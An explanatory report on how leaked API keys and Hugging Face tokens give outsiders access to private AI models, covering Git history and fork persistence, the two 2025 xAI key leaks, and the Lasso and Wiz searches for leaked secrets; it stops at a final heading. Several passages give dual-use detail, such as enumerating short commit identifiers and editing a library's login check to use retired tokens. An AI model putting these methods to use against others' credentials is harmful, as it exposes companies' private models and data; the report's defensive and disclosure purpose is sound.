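# Leaked API keys and access tokens that open private AI models to outsiders

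## How an API key opens a private model and how it becomes public

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove that it may use the service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) AI companies issue keys to customers, who build the companies' models into their own software, and to their own employees, who may use them to work on private models, meaning those not open to the public. A private model may be unreleased, still in development or fine-tuned (trained further on chosen data) for internal use. Anyone who has a working key can use it, and developers sometimes publish one by accident, usually along with code. If the developer works at an AI company, the key may give outsiders access to a private model. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported one such case,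 in which the key of an employee at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave access to unreleased versions of the chatbot Grok.

### From request to reply

A hosted model runs on the company's servers, and the user's program sends it text over the internet and receives text back. A typical request contains the model's name, the text for it to process, and a line that identifies the sender. OpenAI's *API Overview*, a reference page for programmers, shows that line as "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the key.

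When the request arrives, the server looks up the key, finds the account it belongs to, and checks that the key is still valid. It also checks that the key's scope, meaning what the key may reach and do, covers the model named in the request. If everything matches, the model runs and the server returns the answer. Otherwise the server sends back a short refusal. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for credentials of this sort, defines separate codes for different failures. One code covers a credential that has expired or been revoked (switched off at the service that issued it). Another means the credential is valid but its scope is too narrow for the request.

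The server does not verify who is sending the request. Under the standard, anyone who holds a bearer token can use it "in any way that any other party in possession of it can", so the server treats a stranger who sends an employee's key as the employee. Stricter schemes also require the sender to prove possession of a cryptographic key.

Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from a leak. The sample token in Jones and Hardt lasts 3,600 seconds, and OpenAI offers short-lived access tokens as an alternative to its standard keys. An ordinary API key usually works until someone revokes it.

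### Why an employee's key reaches further

Two API keys with the same settings can open different models if they belong to different teams. xAI's *Using Management API* (last updated November 2026) explains that an account manager can limit a key to named models or enter an asterisk instead of a name, which opens every model available to the team that owns the key. The asterisk gives a customer's team whatever models xAI sells to it, but could give a team of xAI's own engineers access to models under test.

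A stranger who finds a key can also look up the names of these models. According to xAI's *Models*, another page of the documentation, a program can request a list of all models "available to the authenticating API key", and the server returns their names and prices. A single request can be enough to show whether a key gives access to any unreleased model.

### Tokens for stored model files

Hugging Face stores public and private model files for people and companies. Its users identify their programs with access tokens, which do the same job as API keys but represent a user's account. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three roles. A "read" token can download anything its owner can read, including the private models of any organisation the owner belongs to. A "write" token can also change anything the owner can change. A "fine-grained" token covers only the models or other resources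 the owner selects.

What a read or write token can open therefore depends on who made it, and hardly at all on its purpose. If an engineer makes a read token to fetch one file, that token also opens every private model the engineer can see at the company. For this reason, Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for software in regular use. Organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans can refuse all other tokens or have an administrator approve each one, but they accept every type by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*. Narrow tokens became easier to make in July 2026, when Hugging Face added ready-made sets of permissions. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists these sets, which include "Full Access".

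An outsider with a leaked API key can query a model that stays on the company's servers. A leaked Hugging Face token can let them download the model files or, if it has write access, change them.

### One leak, step by step

Suppose Ruth, a developer at an AI company, writes a short program that sends test questions to an unreleased model. The program needs her API key, so she puts the key in a settings file named ".env" and has the program read it from there. So far this is good practice, and OpenAI advises loading keys from outside the code.

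Ruth keeps her work in a repository, a project folder together with the record of its past versions. A program called Git adds to that record each time she makes a commit, which is a saved set of changes. Git skips any file she names in a list of exceptions, but she forgets to list the settings file. She then types a command that selects every file in the folder for her first commit. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns against this habit. She makes the commit and publishes the repository on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code.

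That evening she notices the settings file on the public page and deletes it with a second commit. The file disappears from the page, but a new commit adds to the repository's history without erasing earlier commits. Any visitor can still open her first commit and read the key.

Suppose Ruth rewrites the history so that the first commit no longer appears in the list. GitHub warns that the old commit may still be reachable in other people's copies, in stored views of the page, and through any pull request (a proposal to merge changes) that refers to it. To open a stored view, a visitor needs the commit's identifier, a long string that Git computes from the commit's contents. But Leon points out in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that GitHub accepts shortened identifiers of as few as four characters. There are only 65,536 possible identifiers of that length,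 so a program can try them all. Leon works at Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked keys.

Anyone can fork a public repository, which means copying it to another account. If a colleague forked Ruth's project that afternoon, the fork has its own copy of the first commit. Making the original private does not hide that copy, because GitHub's *Forks* explains that a public repository's public forks stay public. If she deletes the original, one of the forks replaces it as the parent of the others.

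Keys committed to a fork can also remain readable through the original repository after the fork is deleted. Leon looked at three much-copied repositories of a large AI company and found 40 working API keys in deleted forks. The people who made the forks had apparently copied the code, typed a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the copy. Three repositories are a tiny sample, but they show that keys do leak this way. The *Exposure Report* by the security company Wiz describes a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork that gave access to about 1,000 private models at one AI company.

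Some copies are outside GitHub's control. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched a public archive of every public commit for those that developers had tried to erase since 2020. The secrets in them (strings that grant access, such as keys, tokens or passwords) earned $25,000 in rewards from the companies concerned. Security companies and thieves also run secret scanning, the automated search of code for strings that look like secrets, and nobody can take back what they have already saved.

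Leon concludes that a commit stays readable as long as at least one fork exists. In its guidance for organisations that run GitHub's software on their own servers, GitHub describes how an administrator can erase a commit once no branch, pull request or fork refers to it. A single forgotten fork can prevent this, and erasing the commit does not remove copies that outsiders have already downloaded.

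Ruth can revoke the key from her account page at the service that issued it. At OpenAI, this takes effect within a few seconds. Every copy of the first commit still contains the key, but it no longer works. GitHub recommends revoking a leaked key before removing it from the commit history, and says the removal may then be unnecessary. *How to Fix a Leaked API Key* (Patel, 2026) compares the key to a house key dropped in a crowded street, where the solution is to change the lock.

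Many developers, like Ruth at first, try to remove a leaked key from their code but don't revoke it. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* scanned the code sites GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025 and found about 22,000 secrets that still worked. The vast majority of developers who had tried to fix the leak had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten its history. The sample exaggerates the problem because it excludes keys that had been revoked. It still shows that thousands of published keys keep working, either because their owners' fixes failed or because their owners never tried to fix the leak.

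### How keys get into public code

Settings files like Ruth's are one of the main ways keys leak. *Dismantling a Critical Supply Chain Risk in VSCode Extension Marketplaces*, Wiz's study of add-ons for a popular code editor, found that the largest source of leaked secrets was hidden files that developers had bundled with the product, especially ".env" files. Many developers skip the settings file and write the key straight into a script, which is quicker. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) describes this as common and shows that it can end with keys exposed on live websites, where the study found 1,748 working keys for 14 services.

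Among people who work on AI, notebooks may be a worse source of leaks. A notebook is a document that combines code, notes and the results of running the code, and data scientists use it for experiments. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* describes Wiz's month-long search of thousands of public repositories, which found more working secrets in notebooks than in any other type of file. Hugging Face tokens were the most common secret in notebooks. Careful developers can leak keys this way too. In one of Wiz's examples, the developer had loaded the key from outside the code, as recommended, but then displayed the program's settings to check them. The notebook saved that output, including the key. Wiz has not published how it chose the repositories, so its rankings show roughly where keys turn up but can't be used as rates.

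Configuration files for AI tools are a newer route. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which appeared in November 2024, is a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools such as a search engine or a database. Each connection needs a credential, and the setup instructions for many tools include pasting it into the configuration file, so a developer who leaks a credential this way may have followed the instructions exactly. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the annual report of a company that scans public code for leaked secrets, counts 24,008 different secrets in such files on GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 worked when the company tested them. Add-on "skills" for AI agents add to the problem, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), because they can expose a credential in plain-language instructions or in output that the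 model then reads, and existing scanners do not cover either place.

One problem is that keys get copied to several places on the machines where people work, and a developer may remember only one or two of those places. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised by a piece of malware and found each working secret in about eight places per machine on average, including settings files, build outputs and tool caches.

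Developers often publish keys from their personal accounts rather than the company's. They try out ideas or finish work in their own repositories, using real keys. Of the secrets Wiz found that could affect a company, 56% were in employees' personal repositories. A company that scans only its official repositories would miss them.

### The stages of a leak

A leak begins with publication, when an outsider could first read the key. GitHub's push protection checks uploads and can stop some keys just before publication. Detection, notice, revocation and use come later, though not always in that order, and some may never happen.

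When someone well-meaning finds a leaked key, whether directly or with a scanner, much depends on who is notified. GitHub scans public repositories and alerts the company that issued the key, if that company has joined its partner programme. The issuer then decides whether to revoke the key, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*. GitGuardian instead emails the person who committed the key, and sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025. That is sensible for a customer's key, but if the key opens an AI company's private models, the warning may reach one employee and not the security team.

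A leaked key stays live, meaning that the service still accepts it, until someone revokes it. Usually the issuer or the key's owner has to do this. Wiz observes that most issuers in GitHub's programme do not revoke keys automatically, for fear of breaking a customer's software. The owner may hesitate for the same reason, since replacing the key, which programmers call rotating it, means updating every program that relied on it. Hugging Face goes further than most issuers by letting anyone who finds one of its tokens submit it to the company's server, which disables the token at once and emails the owner.

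An outsider can start using the key to send requests at any time between its publication and its revocation, either before anyone has sent a warning or long after. These requests arrive under the employee's name, so the company has to distinguish them from the employee's own.

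## Case reports: two xAI keys published in 2025

In 2025, outsiders twice found a working xAI key in a public GitHub repository. An xAI employee published the first in March, and a US government employee published the second in July. Each key gave access to more than fifty models. The March leak is better documented because GitGuardian tested the key and later wrote its own account. Most of what is known about the July leak comes from press reports.

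### The March key

On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian's scanner found an xAI key in a new commit on GitHub, inside a ".env" settings file. The system automatically emailed the person who had made the commit. The email address ended in x.ai, xAI's own domain, so the key probably belonged to an employee rather than a customer. Nobody at GitGuardian noticed the address. The company says the alert was lost among hundreds of others sent at the same time.

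The recipient was a member of xAI's technical staff, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The key kept working after the email was sent, but it isn't known whether the employee read the email, because neither the employee nor xAI answered the site's questions.

About two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys independently found the same key. He wrote about it on LinkedIn and tagged GitGuardian, whose researchers then looked up the old alert and tested the key. It still worked, and its account had access to models that xAI had never released. The researchers decided not to investigate further and to tell xAI immediately.

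GitGuardian's researchers took several hours to find out whom to tell. Many companies put a file called security.txt on their website, which gives outsiders an address for reporting security problems. xAI had no such file. X, the social network that Musk also owns, had one, but it had expired in January 2024 and pointed to a bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) on a platform called HackerOne. GitGuardian didn't want a reward and had had bad experiences reporting leaks this way, so the researchers kept looking and eventually chose an xAI address meant for safety matters.

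GitGuardian emailed xAI at 11 a.m. US Eastern time on 30 April, 59 days after the automated alert. xAI replied twelve hours later and asked GitGuardian to submit the report through HackerOne. A few hours after that, which would be early on 1 May, the repository disappeared from GitHub and the key stopped working. xAI did not tell GitGuardian about the fix.

xAI seems to have closed the leak within a day of hearing about it, even while its official reply was directing the finders elsewhere. Caturegli's public post may have prompted the fix as much as the email did. The leak stayed open for most of the 59 days because the only warning had gone to the person who had leaked the key. GitGuardian could also have acted sooner, since the x.ai address was in its data from the first day. A simple rule that sent alerts about AI companies' own domains to a human would probably have caught the leak.

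### What the March key opened

KrebsOnSecurity reports that GitGuardian found the key could access at least 60 fine-tuned and private models. The account could also use public models, such as grok-2-1212. GitGuardian published the names of four models that did not appear to be public, and these names are most of the evidence about what the models were.

Two of the names, "grok-2.5V" and "research-grok-2p5v-1018", probably refer to the same line of work. The first looks like a version between Grok 2 and Grok 3, and the V may stand for vision, meaning that the model could process images. The second looks like a research build of that version, with "2p5v" standing for 2.5V. The digits "1018" are probably a month and day. Brian Krebs, the journalist behind KrebsOnSecurity, later reported that a model called grok-4-0709 was created on 9 July 2025, which fits that pattern. If 1018 is a date, the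 research build dates from 18 October, presumably in 2024.

Neither name shows how capable the model was or whether xAI ever meant to release it. xAI had launched Grok 3 in February 2025, a few weeks before the leak, so anyone who used the key to try version 2.5 may have been using a model the company had already superseded.

The name "tweet-rejector" suggests a filter for posts on X. It could have screened them for spam or abuse, or sorted them for use as training data. The name doesn't show which, or whether the filter was ever used.

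The most sensitive name is "grok-spacex-2024-11-04", which suggests a version of Grok made for SpaceX in November 2024. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that xAI appeared to have fine-tuned some of the models on SpaceX data and others on Tesla data, but GitGuardian wrote in its own account that it could only speculate about the training data. A copy of Grok reserved for SpaceX staff but not trained on SpaceX documents could easily have the same name. If the model was trained on internal documents, an outsider might have extracted some of their contents by careful questioning, which GitGuardian gives as one reason for stopping where it did. Caturegli saw no sign that the key gave access to government or user data.

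If two of the four published names belong to one project, the full list of 60 may contain many versions of a much smaller number of models. GitGuardian also doesn't say how it established access. It could have counted the private models on the list that xAI's server returns, without sending any of them a question. That list would still be good evidence that the key covered them, though weaker than a reply from each model. Neither account shows that the key allowed its holder to change a model.

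### The July key

On 13 July 2025, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government cost-cutting body associated with Musk, published a script on GitHub, "agent.py", that contained an xAI key. GitGuardian's scanner flagged the key, and Caturegli emailed the employee. The repository disappeared shortly afterwards.

Caturegli said that the key still worked when Krebs published his report on Monday 14 July, so anyone who had copied it on the Sunday could still use it. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* likewise says that nobody had revoked it by the day after the leak. The date it stopped working does not seem to be public, and the latest story on KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives* page for xAI is still the one from July.

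According to Caturegli, the key gave access to at least 52 models. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* calls all 52 private, and CPO Magazine describes them as in development, but Krebs wrote only that xAI used them. These reports name only one of the models, grok-4-0709. xAI had publicly launched Grok 4 a few days before the leak, so at least that model was not private.

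Some of the other models were probably private, since 52 would be a long public catalogue for one company and the March key had reached dozens of private models. But none of these reports includes the full list, so the number of private models is unknown. The evidence is weaker than in March, when GitGuardian itself tested the key and published examples of what it found. The July count includes public models and the two lists may overlap, so 60 and 52 shouldn't be added together, and the lower figure isn't evidence of improvement.

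xAI created grok-4-0709 four days before the leak. Unless the key was also brand new, it must have gained access to the model automatically, as a key with no model restrictions would. As long as a leaked key of that kind stays live, whoever holds it can also use each new model that the company adds for the team.

It is unclear how a government employee came to have such a key. The employee had previously worked for several of Musk's companies, so the key may have been left over from an earlier job, in which case xAI had failed to revoke it when the employee left. Or xAI may have issued it for the government work, giving someone outside the company much wider access than an ordinary customer would need. In either case, a search for commits by current xAI employees could have missed the leak.

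In his July report, Krebs also calls the person behind the March leak a DOGE employee, and CPO Magazine repeats this. In his May report, he had described the person as a member of xAI's technical staff, which fits the x.ai address that GitGuardian saw. The person could have worked for both, but neither report gives evidence of this.

### What xAI and GitHub changed

xAI appears to have made no public statement about either leak. Its safety framework of December 2025 would have been a natural place for one. In it, xAI (2025) says that its security is good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The measures it lists include encrypting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), giving staff access according to their role, and monitoring for unauthorised transfers. The framework mentions neither leak, nor leaked keys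 in general.

That claim may be true, since nobody has reported that either key exposed model weights. But the list mostly covers ways to keep model files from leaving the company, and an outsider with a leaked key can use a private model without obtaining its files. Role-based access is the listed measure most relevant to the two cases. If xAI had it in early 2025, one employee's role gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models.

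xAI now has a security.txt file with an address for reporting vulnerabilities, and it accepts reports by email as well as through HackerOne. In the file, xAI reserves its safety address for problems with a model's behaviour, such as tricks that get around its restrictions. GitGuardian's email in April 2025 may therefore have gone to the wrong team, which would help to explain the unhelpful reply. xAI also excludes unvalidated findings from automated tools, which might include a bare scanner alert like the one of 2 March. The file expired on 7 June 2026, and X's file had also expired when GitGuardian consulted it.

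More importantly, xAI now works with GitHub's secret scanning programme. By May 2026, xAI was promising on its *Security* page for API users to disable any key the programme found and email the owner. The October 2026 version, SpaceXSI's *Security*, repeats the promise under the company's current name in the documentation. Disabling the key fixes the main fault of the March case, because the leak can end even if the employee never opens an email. The page is written for customers and does not say whether xAI treats its own engineers' keys the same way, though it probably does. The arrangement also depends on GitHub finding the key, so it does not protect keys published on sites that GitHub does not scan.

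GitHub had no specific rule to catch the xAI key in the March commit. It started to recognise xAI keys later that spring, as its *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (May 2025) shows. On 22 July, nine days after the second leak, GitHub announced in *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025) that it would test whether leaked xAI keys still worked.

GitHub then announced push protection for these keys in *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (August 2025). The 5 August announcement covers about two months of changes, so the protection may already have been active on 13 July. If it was, the employee must have overridden it or uploaded the script in a way that avoided the check.

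GitHub made these changes in large batches, and the July batch alone covered more than 30 companies. The changes may have been a response to the leaks, but xAI keys might well have been added that summer anyway.

Some services let a customer restrict a key to certain network addresses, such as those of an office, so that it won't work anywhere else. GitGuardian's reference page *X AI API Key* lists this feature as unsupported for xAI's keys. A leaked xAI key will therefore work from anywhere, and the owner's main way to limit the damage in advance is to give the key a narrow scope.

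### How much two cases can show

Both keys leaked through ordinary mistakes. One developer published a key in a settings file, and another published one in a script. Anyone who found either key could have used it without breaking into xAI. The key in the March case stayed valid for two months after a correct and prompt warning.

The two cases are weak evidence of how often xAI staff leak keys. GitGuardian's reference page gives a rate of about 10 xAI keys per million commits, but it does not count staff keys separately, and most of the keys presumably belong to customers. Estimating how often staff keys leak would require both the number leaked and the number staff hold. Caturegli told Krebs that the repeated leaks were a sign of "a broken security culture", but the remark comes in a passage about DOGE staff and does not name xAI. The March key's broad access suggests that xAI granted permissions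 too freely, but two leaks are too few to show that xAI is worse than its competitors. Reporters were watching Musk's companies and DOGE unusually closely in 2025, so competitors' leaks may have attracted less attention.

The cases are also unrepresentative because of how they came to light. GitGuardian's scanner, Caturegli and Krebs played a part in both. Without Caturegli's post, the March leak might have remained one unread alert among many, and GitGuardian's records may contain others like it. A leak by an employee who commits from a personal email address would be even harder to spot. A developer who revokes a key within minutes leaves nothing to report. Keys that work for a long time are more likely to be found and written about, so 59 days is not a reliable estimate of a typical lifetime.

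The reports also don't establish whether anyone misused the keys. None of them describes an attack, and Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025), an entry in a database of security incidents, classifies the March case as research that ended in responsible disclosure. But the entry cites only the KrebsOnSecurity story, and neither Krebs nor GitGuardian could see xAI's records of who had used the key.

xAI could have looked, though perhaps only at part of the period. Under its current rules for customers, the company keeps the text of requests and replies for 30 days by default and then deletes it. If the same rule applied to the employee's account in 2025, then by the time xAI revoked the March key it had already lost the text of anything a stranger had asked during the first month.

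## Targeted searches: Hugging Face tokens in 2023 and AI companies in 2025

The two xAI key leaks happened to become news, but two security companies have searched for leaks more systematically. In November 2023 Lasso Security, a startup that sells protection for language models, looked for leaked Hugging Face tokens and checked what each one could open. In November 2025 Wiz published a search that began with a list of leading AI companies and looked for any working secret that they or their staff had leaked, which shows how common leaks are among such companies. Neither Lasso nor Wiz published how many AI companies had leaked a key to a private model, which is the figure that would matter most here.

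### How Lasso found the tokens

By late 2023 Hugging Face hosted more than 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets, and a single token could open all of a company's private files there. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the Lasso team used the ordinary search functions of GitHub and Hugging Face to find text shaped like a token. The first GitHub search matched about 2,400 results but showed only 100, so the team ran many narrower searches to see the rest. Hugging Face's search was less exact and returned text that only resembled the query.

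Some of the strings such a search finds no longer work, and others were never tokens. The team therefore sent each one to a Hugging Face service that identifies a token's owner. For each working token, the service returned the owner's name, email address and organisations, along with the permissions of both the owner and the token. The team then listed every model and dataset, public or private, that the owners could reach.

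The count of valid tokens is reliable because Hugging Face's own server confirmed each one, but it probably understates how many working tokens were public that month. Wiz later pointed out that an ordinary GitHub search misses secrets in old commits and deleted forks. If a developer had deleted a token with a second commit, as Ruth did with her key, Lasso would probably not have found it.

### What the tokens could reach

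Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which together gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google, VMware and Hugging Face itself. An organisation on Hugging Face is a shared account, and many belong to groups other than companies, such as EleutherAI and BigScience, two research groups that Lasso names.

Of the 1,681 tokens, 655 (39%) had write permission, but only 77 of these could write to an organisation's files. A write token can change only what its owner can, and many of the owners may have belonged to no organisation or had only a reader's role in one. Any member can read an organisation's private models, so the number of tokens that could read them was probably well above 77, but Lasso did not publish it.

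The tokens also gave access to more than 10,000 private models and more than 2,500 datasets. The average of about six private models per token is probably misleading. A token that Wiz later found in a deleted fork could open about 1,000 private models, and ten like it would account for Lasso's whole total. Most of Lasso's tokens may have opened no private models.

A private model on Hugging Face can be a company's next product or a student's abandoned experiment, and Lasso did not distinguish between them. So the figure of 10,000 isn't comparable to the 60 models that xAI's March key opened, which all belonged to one AI developer. Companies that sell access to their best models also tend to keep them on their own servers, where a Hugging Face token doesn't work. The Lasso search shows that leaked tokens opened many private models, but it is much weaker evidence about the most advanced ones.

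Outsiders could already get copies of the best-known models in Lasso's report, because Meta had released Llama 2, EleutherAI had released Pythia and BigScience had released Bloom. The tokens also made it possible to change the originals. Lasso also had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and anyone who tampered with those could have affected many other developers' models.

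The team tested some of this access by creating an empty model called "test" in Meta's Llama organisation, and the model appeared on the site. This went further than GitGuardian was willing to go with xAI's March key, and it makes the evidence stronger because it shows that the permissions worked. For the 10,000 private models, the evidence is mostly a list. Lanyado puts "steal" in quotation marks when describing them, and the only reported download is of a private Microsoft model.

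### A retired token that still worked

The team downloaded the Microsoft model with an "org_api" token, a kind that belonged to an organisation as a whole and not to one of its members. Hugging Face had already announced that these tokens were deprecated, meaning that people should stop using them, and its Python library did not accept them for login.

But users can edit the library, because it runs on their own computers. Lasso made small changes to the login function so it no longer checked the token type, and found that Hugging Face's servers still accepted the old tokens for reading, but not for writing. An organisation that had moved to newer tokens and forgotten about its old ones could still have exposed its private models through them.

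Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it, and the old tokens stopped working for reading too. Until then, they had appeared invalid to anyone who used Hugging Face's standard library, which probably included most of their owners.

### Two mistakes in the press coverage

News reports spread two errors about Lasso's figures, and both still turn up in searches for the story. The first is that all the tokens were on Hugging Face. Techzine's *Hackers could edit popular LLMs through exposed API tokens on Hugging Face* says so, and TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* gives the same impression. Lanyado says the team found them on Hugging Face and GitHub, but doesn't say how many came from each. Readers who believe the error will miss that Hugging Face could not fix the whole problem alone, since it has no control over what people publish on GitHub.

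The second error makes the leak look much worse than it was. The 655 tokens with write permission belonged to users, and only 77 of them could write to any organisation's files. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* attributes all 655 to organisations, which would mean that outsiders could have altered the files of about nine in ten of the 723 organisations. Even 77 is not a count of organisations, because some of those tokens may have given access to the same organisation, and one token may have given access to several.

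SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* gets both points right, but says that Hugging Face retired the org_api tokens during Lasso's investigation. Lasso's account implies that Hugging Face retired them before the investigation.

### What Hugging Face has changed since

Lasso wrote to all the affected users and organisations, which was easier because the server had supplied an email address with every working token. Many recipients, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, revoked their tokens and removed them from the public code on the same day. Hugging Face then told TechTarget that it had invalidated every token Lasso had found.

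The two companies disagreed about who was at fault. Hugging Face said that users had posted their own tokens and advised them not to. Lanyado argued that Hugging Face should constantly scan public places for its tokens and revoke them or warn their owners, as GitHub already did with some of its own credentials. Developers did make the mistakes, but only Hugging Face could reduce the harm for everyone at once. Hugging Face has since adopted much of what Lasso asked for.

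In December 2023 Hugging Face promised companies finer control over what a token can reach, and in 2024 it made fine-grained tokens the default. SecurityWeek reported the change after intruders had got into Spaces, where Hugging Face users run small applications. In announcing the change, Hugging Face also said that it was "completely removing org tokens", which would make it easier to trace who had done what. Tokens with broad read or write permission still exist.

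Hugging Face also started looking for leaks. Leon announced its partnership with Truffle Security in *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets*, and Hugging Face now runs that company's scanner on every upload. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that the scanner checks whether each secret works, including secrets for other companies' services. If one does, Hugging Face emails the user who uploaded it. Users can turn these emails off.

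Hugging Face said in December 2023 that it was working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public repositories. More than a year later, GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (2025) listed Hugging Face user tokens among the types its scanner had recently started to detect.

Hugging Face now lets administrators of organisations on paid plans see every token with access to the organisation's files, including tokens no longer in use. On the Enterprise plan, administrators can also permanently revoke a token's access and create service accounts, which belong to the organisation rather than to an employee. Automated software can then use its own token with narrow permissions instead of an engineer's. For some automated jobs, developers no longer need to store a token, because Hugging Face issues a short-lived one at the start of each run.

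Perhaps the most useful change is the service that lets anyone disable a leaked Hugging Face token. A researcher who repeated Lasso's search today could submit all the tokens together instead of waiting for hundreds of owners to read their email. The service gives the same reply whether or not a token was real, so a thief can't use it to test stolen tokens.

### Tokens that still leak

These changes have not stopped the leaks. In 2025 the security company Tenable reported a Hugging Face token with wide permissions in the code of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source project for models that handle images and text. Its *LLaVA-NeXT HuggingFace Token Disclosure* advised people to treat the models of three organisations as untrusted until someone fixed the problem. No fix was available when Tenable published the warning, and someone had proposed a change to the project's code partly to get the maintainers'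 attention.

In 2026, Truffle Security ran a much larger search, scanning the public datasets on Hugging Face. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that it found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. The total is less than half of Lasso's, but this isn't evidence of a decline, because Lasso searched code on two sites with simple tools, while Truffle Security searched datasets, which contain vast amounts of text copied from elsewhere.

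Of the tokens that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 had leaked elsewhere before other people copied them into a dataset along with the surrounding code or text. Only 63 came from owners who had accidentally uploaded their own. This weakens Hugging Face's email warnings, because they go to the person who uploaded the dataset. When the token is someone else's, that person has probably never heard of its owner and can't replace it.

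Hugging Face could avoid the problem with its own tokens by revoking them, no matter who uploads them. According to Ayrey, it does so automatically for Enterprise organisations. This protection did not cover the live tokens in the datasets. Some belonged to people with considerable access, including researchers at two AI labs who had left upload tokens in datasets they published. Ayrey doesn't say how many private models any of the tokens could open.

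Hugging Face tokens also leak more often than keys for a single company's chatbot. GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* gives a rate of 114 per million commits, compared with about 10 for xAI keys. The most likely reason is that far more developers use Hugging Face, so the gap doesn't show that its users are more careless.

### Wiz's search of the Forbes AI 50

Lasso had searched for tokens and then identified their owners, whereas Wiz started with the companies on the Forbes AI 50, the business magazine *Forbes*'s list of prominent AI companies that are not traded on a stock exchange. The list therefore excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had featured most prominently in coverage of Lasso's search. It includes Anthropic, which develops its own models, but also Glean, which makes workplace search software, and Crusoe, which builds data centres. A leak at a company like Crusoe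 could be serious without involving any private model.

SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy. They expected any AI company with enough activity on GitHub to have exposed secrets. They also assumed that a standard scan of the companies' official repositories would find little, because GitHub, the companies and various security firms were already scanning those. So they widened the search in three ways, which they call depth, perimeter and coverage.

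For depth, the researchers looked in places that ordinary searches miss. They read the full history of each repository and its forks, including deleted forks. They also read the logs of automated jobs, which sometimes record a key that a program used, and gists, which are short pieces of text or code that people share on GitHub outside any repository.

For the perimeter of the search, the researchers added the public repositories and gists of people who worked for the companies or contributed to their code. GitHub publicly lists some of an organisation's members. The researchers identified others from clues such as their contributions and matching accounts on other sites, and checked the candidates before including them.

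Many scanners did not recognise the key formats of newer AI services, such as Perplexity, a search engine, and Weights & Biases, which developers use to record how they trained their models. Wiz expanded its coverage to include these formats and those of several Chinese AI companies.

Wiz does not say how many leaks each of the three steps added, but one result suggests that the perimeter mattered a good deal. The smallest company with a leak had 14 members on GitHub and no public repositories, so a scan limited to company repositories would have had nothing to search. The secret presumably came from a member's own page.

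### What the 65% counts

Wiz found a verified leak, meaning a secret that worked when tested, at 65% of the companies it analysed. It analysed the Forbes AI 50 except for "the few without a GitHub presence", and does not say how many companies that left.

The 65% is a share of the companies with a GitHub footprint, as SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* reports. Wiz says in its summary that it looked at 50 companies, and SecureWorld applies the 65% to all of them, but 65% of 50 is 32.5, which isn't a whole number of companies. If the "few" companies without a GitHub footprint were a handful, about 30 companies had a leak.

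Wiz sells a product that finds leaks, and its researchers expected to find some, but this probably did not inflate the count much, because they only counted secrets that worked. There is more uncertainty about whether the secrets belonged to the companies. Wiz checked that the people it added were connected to the companies, but does not explain how it decided whether a key in someone's personal repository was related to their employer. A key for an engineer's hobby project would also have worked when tested. Wiz may have excluded such keys, but if it did not, the share of companies with a leak that mattered to them is lower than 65%.

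The leaked secrets varied widely. SecurityWeek lists keys for Weights & Biases, Hugging Face and the voice company ElevenLabs, which could plausibly lead to models or training data. It also lists keys for Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and Infura, a service for connecting to blockchains, which don't give access to language models. Wiz says only that some of the leaks could have exposed private models, training data or information about how a company is organised.

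Wiz describes three quite different leaks in some detail. At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, Wiz found several keys for LangSmith, the company's service for monitoring those applications. Anyone with some of these keys could manage the organisation's account and list its members, which would help someone planning an attack. Wiz does not report that the keys gave access to any model.

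In the second case, the researchers found that ElevenLabs had leaked a key to its own service in a configuration file for AI tools. The key was for the enterprise tier, which is sold to large customers. This is the closest parallel to the xAI leaks, since a company that builds models had leaked a key to its own product. Wiz does not say whether the key gave access to anything beyond what an ordinary enterprise customer can use, so there is no evidence that it opened an unreleased model.

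The third company, which did not give Wiz permission to name it, owned the Hugging Face token that was left in a deleted fork and gave access to about 1,000 private models. Its employees had also leaked several Weights & Biases keys, which exposed the training data of many private models. This is the only case Wiz reports in which a leak clearly opened private models, and Lasso's simpler search would have missed a token in a deleted fork.

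Larger companies have more people who can make a mistake, but one with 60 public repositories and 28 members on GitHub had no leak. It was the largest company without one. Wiz thinks it probably manages its secrets well, which is plausible, but it could also have been lucky.

### When nobody answers

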